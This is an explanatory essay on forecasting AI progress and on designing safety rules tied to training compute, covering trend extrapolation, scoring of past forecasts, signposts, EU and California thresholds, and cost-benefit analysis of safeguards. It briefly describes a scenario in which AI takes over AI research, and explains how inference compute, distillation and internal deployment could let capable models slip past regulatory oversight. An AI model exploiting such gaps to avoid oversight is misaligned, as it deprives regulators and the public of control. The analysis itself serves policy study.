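Trends do end. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of aircraft engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The last technology had reached its limit, and there was neither the money nor the political will to develop another. An engineer who knew the limit and an economist who knew what governments would fund could have predicted this together. The end of an epidemic's growth is even easier to predict, because the number of people left to infect limits it.

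A plateau deserves extra weight when the forecaster can name the mechanism and give a rough date. The forecast that horizon growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute met this standard. If growth didn't slow, *METR Time Horizons* predicted horizons of about six months in early 2028, which would probably be enough to double the pace of companies' internal research. METR found in November that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, when public models' horizons were still around a week. The two measures of pace may differ, but someone waiting for a six-month horizon as a sign of faster research would probably have waited too long.

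Splitting a trend into its parts also helps. In the earlier calculation for chips, cheaper hardware and better methods kept effective compute growing about fourfold a year even after budgets levelled off. A forecaster who expects budgets to level off should therefore predict a slowdown, and needs a separate argument about hardware or methods to predict a plateau. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend growth into an S-shape eventually, but say nobody knows when, and recommend tracking the frictions quantitatively.

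In a related result, Ge and colleagues prove that if the gains from several technologies multiply together and the technologies mature one after another, the total can grow roughly exponentially for a long time. Growth slows each time one of them levels off, and the total plateaus after the last one does. They conclude that AI needs another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning to keep its pace, and they leave specialists to judge whether one is coming. There was some warning of the reasoning breakthrough. Researchers were prompting models to reason step by step in 2022, two years before OpenAI released the first model trained to do it, so a careful list of candidates drawn up in 2023 could have included such training.

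For a trend whose causes are a mystery, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, for a trend that is t years old,

chance that it ends within s years = s ÷ (t + s).

If the current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ (2 + 7), or 22 percent. This chance depends on what counts as the trend. The faster growth since 2024 is only about two and a half years old, so the chance that it changes within two years is 44 percent, and it could either speed up or slow down.

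Lindy's law also applies to bottlenecks. Processor clock speeds have been stuck for about 21 years, so their chance of staying stuck for another four is 21 ÷ 25, or 84 percent. A shortage of AI memory that began two and a half years ago has a 38 percent chance of lasting another four years. Forecasters can't use Lindy's law to settle whether a trend will continue or a limit will stop it, but they can use it to set starting weights when they know nothing else. Someone who knows how long it takes to build a memory factory should use that instead.

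A trend forecast should also come with a range. Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, brings together a decade of work on time-series models of how technologies improve. In a simple model of this type, each year's growth is an average plus a random shock of typical size s. With m years of data, the typical error of a forecast t years ahead is

s × √(t + t²/m).

The second term appears because the forecaster estimates the average from only m years of data. With seven years of data and shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude, a four-year forecast has a typical error of 0.75 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5.6 in either direction. This range covers only shocks like those in the data, so the table still needs a separate case for a new kind of limit.

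### How AI forecasts have scored

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers and expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
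|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Will OpenAI raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high"? | 30% chance | Yes |

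The forecasters' worst errors were about security, revenue and weapons. Some who explained their Cybench answers said the tasks were hard, without checking how fast scores were rising. On weapons, many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise, which is a bottleneck argument. But the answer to that question depended on how OpenAI classified its own models. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, so the forecasters may have been more wrong about the rating than about the danger.

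Forecasts over longer periods were further off. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders overestimated it a little. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

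Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He blames some of his other misses on forecasting a value halfway between two trends. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or growth would return to its old rate. Over 18 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 6, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 23. A single forecast of about 14 would have been wrong in both cases. Giving both forecasts, with a probability for each, would have been more informative and easier to revise when the faster trend continued.

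Expecting a trend to speed up can instead lead forecasters to predict progress too soon. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By October Todd put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. Naam compares the scenario with the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, and finds its time horizons more than 100 times too long. The forecast can therefore look nearly right or badly wrong, depending on whether it is judged against benchmarks or ordinary work.

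The project also showed a simple way to revise a forecast. When it published the scenario, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end of that year was 33 months away. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those become 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeover of AI research and what follows to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Using one pace for everything is crude, since revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario while the speed-up in AI research was well behind.

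These scores favour trend forecasts over forecasts of a plateau, but they cover one period in which AI improved unusually fast. Hundreds of forecasts that were too low for the same reason count as little more than one observation. If spending on chips levelled off in 2029, many trend forecasts would be too high at once, and that year's scores might favour forecasters who did badly in this period.

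### Signposts and revision dates

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would show a constraint easing or tightening. It is useful only if the forecaster thinks it is much more likely in some cases than in others. Suppose the signpost in the invented example is that, by the end of 2027, someone publishes a model that matches current performance with half the scarce input. The forecaster gives this an 80 percent chance if a substitute will arrive in time, 50 percent if it will arrive late and 10 percent if the limit will hold.

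The overall chance of seeing the signpost is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46 percent. If it appears, the weight on "in time" rises to 0.32 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.70, and the forecast for the capability rises from 33 to 48 percent. If it doesn't appear, the forecast falls to 20 percent. The forecaster can publish both numbers now, with the date of the revision, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the current forecast, or the forecaster has made a mistake. Here, 0.46 × 48 + 0.54 × 20 is about 33.

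When an expected signpost doesn't appear, forecasters should give that scenario less weight but not rule it out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt revisited an argument that larger reinforcement learning runs would bring very fast progress that year. He thought that if the argument had been right, time horizons might already have reached eight hours. GPT-5's was a little over two, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. His revision was reasonable on the evidence, but someone who had ruled out very fast progress would have been badly surprised.

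The measurement behind a signpost can change too. METR's January revision, which added new tasks, raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, although the models were the same. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 fell. A tenfold rise in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

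A test can also run out of hard questions. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, though the results looked roughly on trend. A forecaster who saw the chart go flat above 16 hours could have concluded that the trend had ended, when the test had only reached its limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks for METR's next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but warned that measurement was getting harder.

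Each signpost therefore needs a source, a version of the test, a threshold, a date and a rule for what happens if the measurement is discontinued. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April, so nobody could score the answers.

### "Something will turn up"

Critics can object that giving weight to an unknown substitute makes a forecast impossible to refute, because if no substitute has appeared by 2028, the forecaster can say that one will appear by 2032. This is true of forecasts that say only that something will turn up, but it is equally true of forecasts that nothing will, if they give no date.

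Alexander argues that people who expect AI to level off should present a model of the process or explain why they reject Lindy's law. People who expect the trend to continue should explain their forecast too, because it assumes that someone will find a substitute for each shortage. Both sides can do this by stating what the substitute must do, which candidates might do it, by when, and how to score the result.

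For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, developers will be able to train a model that matches today's models on rare diseases with a tenth of the human-written text. The forecaster might give better use of repeated text a 15 percent chance of working, model-written text that specialists check 15 percent, and a method nobody has named yet 5 percent. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 31 percent. In January 2029, the forecaster would check the result using a test of medical knowledge named in advance.

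A common way to score such a claim is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If no substitute arrives, a forecast of 31 percent scores 0.10 and a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.81. If one does arrive, the scores are 0.48 and 0.01. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, so the test needs many claims. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to each of ten substitutes for unrelated inputs, and none of them arrives. If those probabilities were right, the chance of that result was less than 3 percent, so the forecaster should give the next substitute a lower probability.

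The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This record is hard to judge without probabilities, because bold predictions should often fail. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) solves this by naming two tasks in each of five fields, one that AI has about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20 percent chance. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

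The probabilities in the table of cases need their own scores. If the limit holds until 2030, that outcome tests only the 10 percent estimate, leaving the 25 and 60 percent estimates untested. Signposts help because they produce results every year. If a deadline passes without a substitute, a forecaster who still expects one can write a new claim with a later date, but the old claim and its score stay on the record.

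## Hedging decisions: safety rules tied to one input

Writing a safety rule for AI requires a forecast, because the rule has to identify dangerous systems that don't exist yet. A compute threshold is a legal or policy trigger set at a fixed amount of training compute. It works only if dangerous capability continues to require at least that much.

### Why regulators count training compute

Lawmakers wanted a test that developers could apply before releasing a model. Nobody can list everything a new model can do, and users discover some of its abilities only after release. A developer can estimate training compute while still planning the run, and scaling laws loosely link compute to performance.

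*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission, adds that outsiders can check how much compute was used in training. The company that rents out the chips, for example, knows roughly how much a customer has used. Large training runs are also expensive, so a threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to comply. The study considers compute the best measure of a model's potential before release, but recommends using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy", though the most suitable one at present.

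### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 FLOP, or high capabilities at any size | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force |
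| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Public reports on each model and incident reports | Enacted September 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the government | Rescinded January 2025 |

The 10^23 figure is only a guide, since the Commission also looks at what a model can do. The 10^25 figure creates a legal presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

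Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes the changes of July 2026, which postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI. They did not change the 10^25 threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

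California's SB 53 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

Both laws count compute beyond pre-training. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Neither counts the compute that customers use to run the finished model.

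The EU also uses compute to decide when a modified model counts as new. The usual threshold is a third of the original training compute. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that much smaller amounts of fine-tuning have quickly changed what a model can do.

### Should the line go up or down?

The EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 was just below the compute used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 100 times the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic'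 AI model threshold* that France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it should keep picking out the most advanced models, and their training compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to rise to 6.4 × 10^26 after three years. If it should keep catching every model with a particular dangerous capability, and better methods cut the compute needed for that capability to a third each year, the threshold has to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of about 1,700.

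The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But whether a model is still among the best matters little when forecasting a specific harm. An ability that could help someone cause a disaster in 2023 can still do so in 2026 unless defences have improved, and by then many more developers can afford to build a model with that ability. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

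### More compute after release

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes two ways inference compute could undermine these thresholds. In one, developers or users give a finished model more compute for each answer. Ord cites estimates that increasing inference compute by a factor of 10 improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 3 to 10.

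For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and given ten times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are well above the EU threshold, but the model's actual training compute is below it. Ord's earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the inference compute and matches one trained with 10^27.

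Ord explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that using 10,000 times the compute makes each use cost 10,000 times as much, so a 10-cent answer would cost $1,000. A company could not serve millions of customers at that price, but a person who needs only a few answers to build a weapon might pay it. Ord therefore expects heavy use of inference to make stolen or freely available models less useful to businesses but some kinds of misuse easier.

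In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this reasoning model with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The case shows that a model below the threshold can be highly capable, but DeepSeek's training methods may explain much of the result, so it is unclear how much inference compute contributed.

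Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

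Either factor is consistent with Ord's estimate. With a factor of 25, ten times the inference compute is worth about 5 times the training compute, and with a factor of 14 it is worth about 7 times. The model in the example would then perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The reply's stronger argument is that extra tokens can substitute for training compute only up to a point. In every half-year of data, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens, and models trained with more compute did better at any given number. A jump from 10^24 to the equivalent of 10^27 in training compute therefore looks unlikely with current methods, although the point where extra tokens stop helping has generally risen over time. Ord had also noted these plateaus and concluded that regulators need not abandon thresholds.

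The data cover single runs of a benchmark, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that they do not capture repeated attempts followed by a check of the results. The reply is therefore less reassuring about finding software flaws, where attackers can work that way.

### More compute during training

Ord's other argument is about developers who use inference compute to make better training data. A model thinks for a long time about each problem, and the developer distils its answers into a new model that can give them quickly. The new model can then think for a long time to produce still better answers, which are used to train the next model.

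Google DeepMind used this loop in AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of how to play Go well. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through moves before each turn, and then trained its network to predict the moves the search chose. A better network made the next search stronger. After 72 hours of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its network could play at a professional level without any search.

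Most human work lacks the clear winner that a game of Go has. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no company make the loop work for language models, and thought it might soon stop producing gains. Ruiloba Portilla considers the argument about the loop harder to dismiss than the one about deployment, mainly because long answers are getting cheaper. By one estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks falls by a factor of 73 a year, or 27 with an outlier removed and a different averaging method. This makes the loop affordable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made it work.

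Compute thresholds handle this route better in one respect, since both laws count much of the compute involved. However, Ord points out that the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a developer could improve a model internally for months without outsiders knowing. California partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

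As Caparelli Piochi warns, distillation can also give a small model under the threshold much of a large model's ability.

### Other triggers and what they cost

A compute threshold can work well as a first filter if there is some way to catch the dangerous models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate them. In California, the law doesn't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever its capabilities, unless the legislature changes the definition.

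**Measured capability.** Regulators could apply strict duties to any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing. This rule addresses the danger directly and works however the developer produced those abilities, but the tests have to account for inference compute. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing models at the largest inference budget available to customers. That would not work for a model anyone can download, because its users set their own budgets.

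Such tests need staff and usually come after the developer has paid for training. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation takes four people six weeks, and the unit can spend a third of its time on evaluations, it could examine about 23 models a year. That would cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models but not every model above 10^25 FLOP. A regulator with limited staff may therefore need the compute filter to decide which models to test first.

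A rule can combine several inputs. Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to make use of long answers. This would catch more reasoning models, but the boundary would be less clear. A study for the Commission proposes adding the number of people who use a model (CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*). That makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but much less for a weapon that one person could build.

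A rule that applies when either of two triggers is met covers more models, both dangerous and harmless, than a rule that requires both. Suppose each trigger misses 20 percent of dangerous models and includes 10 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that applies when either is met misses only 4 percent of dangerous models but includes 19 percent of harmless ones. A rule that requires both includes only 1 percent of harmless models but misses 36 percent of dangerous ones. California's heaviest duties apply only when both compute and revenue are high, which spares small companies but also exempts any that build something dangerous.

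Another hedge is to review the threshold on a schedule. The European Commission must update its thresholds "when necessary", but has no fixed date for doing so. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute over capability tests. Yearly reviews still leave a gap. If training efficiency triples each year, then by the next review a new model trained just below the threshold could match one that would have needed three times as much compute a year earlier. More frequent changes would make it harder for companies to plan and give them more chances to lobby.

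**Expected progress.** A trigger can also respond to a forecast. The EU already does this for compute. A provider must notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

Anthropic applies the idea to something much harder to measure. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, and the threshold applies if the company observes or expects that acceleration. In an amended November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

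This kind of trigger gives a company more time to prepare. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and the company starts only after observing the danger, it goes nine months without protection. But the trigger depends on judgement. Anthropic made the forecast itself, and outsiders can't fully check it. A company under commercial pressure could also talk itself into expecting less danger. A better rule would set the probability of danger at which it applies and have someone outside the company estimate the current probability.

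### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Setting that probability requires a comparison of costs. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would avert a loss of L if the harm occurs. Without it, the expected loss is the probability p times L. The safeguard is therefore worth buying when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 20 percent. In the earlier example, someone who assumes that the limit holds forecasts 10 percent, so the expected loss is 0.5 and it is better to wait. Someone who allows for a substitute forecasts 33 percent, so the expected loss is 1.65 and it is better to act. Leaving out the substitute therefore reverses the decision.

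L is the loss that the safeguard averts, which may be less than the total harm. If the safeguard works only half the time, it averts 2.5 on average and the line rises to 40 percent, so waiting is better even under the 33 percent forecast. If the loss is 100, the line falls to 1 percent and acting is better under both forecasts. An argument about a bottleneck matters for a decision only if it moves the forecast across the line, so it is worth calculating the line before spending months on the forecast.

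Waiting for more information can also be the best choice. In the earlier example, a signpost due at the end of 2027 would move the forecast to 48 percent if it appeared and to 20 percent if it didn't. Suppose the safeguard costs 1.5, which puts the threshold for building it at 30 percent, and the builder could still finish it in time after learning whether the signpost had appeared.

- Acting now costs 1.5.
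- Never acting has an expected cost of 1.65.
- Waiting and acting only if the signpost appears has an expected cost of about 1.24.

If the safeguard costs 1, waiting saves nothing, because the forecast without the signpost is exactly at the 20 percent threshold. Waiting is also worthless if the safeguard would take too long to build, so a cheap first step, such as hiring evaluators or drafting the rule, may be worth taking early.

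### Choosing when people disagree about the odds

The cost-loss rule requires a single probability, and people who disagree about substitutes may never agree on one. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such situations. The analyst works out how each available action would perform in many possible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in all of them.

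The table applies a simple version of this to the same example. A full safeguard costs 1 and averts the whole loss of 5, while a partial one costs 0.4 and averts 70 percent of the loss. Each figure is the cost of the safeguard plus the expected loss that remains. Regret is how much a choice's figure exceeds that of the best choice in the same case.

| Choice | Limit holds (10% risk) | Substitute comes late (25%) | Substitute comes in time (60%) | Largest regret |
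|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.50 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Partial safeguard | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Full safeguard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The partial safeguard is the best choice in only one of the three cases, but it is never far from the best. Someone certain that the limit will hold loses 0.05 by accepting the safeguard. It has the lowest expected loss for any overall forecast between about 11 and 40 percent, so people with widely different forecasts in that range can still agree to use it.

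A partial safeguard is not always robust. If it averted only 30 percent of the loss for the same price, it would cost 2.50 when a substitute came in time, and the full safeguard would be the better hedge. The result also depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the table had no column for the substitute, doing nothing would look best.

A plausible partial safeguard for AI rules is to require many developers to report basic facts and incidents, and to reserve more demanding duties for models with worrying results in capability tests. Reporting takes little effort and helps regulators see where a threshold is failing. But it prevents little harm by itself, so its value depends on whether the regulator can act quickly on what it learns.

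### Preparing for substitutes that never come

Someone can always name another possible substitute for a regulated input, so a regulator who prepares for all of them will waste a lot of money. Suppose there are ten routes to a harm, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 5, and each needs its own safeguard, which costs 1. Buying all ten safeguards costs 10 and averts an expected loss of 5. A single safeguard that works against all ten routes would be worth buying at any price below 5. Incident reporting and emergency plans come closer to that single safeguard than a new threshold for every input does, because they are useful however a developer reached the capability.

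Over-hedging also causes harm that does not appear in a budget. A lower compute threshold extends the rules to university groups and small companies, some of which may give up useful projects. It also gives evaluators more harmless models to check, so a unit of 36 people may miss a dangerous model. If officials repeatedly prepare for dangers that do not arrive, companies and voters may ignore the next warning.

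A ban gives up more than any other hedge. The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The agreement would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would partly limit developers' ability to improve models through reinforcement learning instead. If AI could kill everyone, the cost-loss rule can justify such a ban even when the probability is low. But the ban would give up much of the benefit of advanced AI, and nobody can estimate a small probability of an unprecedented event very precisely. If the rule favors a ban above a probability of 1 percent, it is of little use to a forecaster who can't tell 0.3 percent from 3 percent.

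A safeguard can be a reasonable hedge even if it turns out to be unnecessary. A harm forecast at 33 percent should fail to occur about two times in three, so a regulator who was right to act will usually look too cautious afterwards. Whether the abandoned American effort to make oil from coal was a mistake depends on how likely expensive oil seemed at the time and what the programme cost, not on the later price of oil.

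Regulators can limit the waste by deciding in advance when a safeguard should end. A rule aimed at reasoning models below the main threshold could expire after three years unless tests found a dangerous ability in at least one of them. The tests would have to be thorough, or the rule might lapse only because they missed such a model. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to wait instead of complying, so it suits cheap and reversible measures better than those that take years to build.
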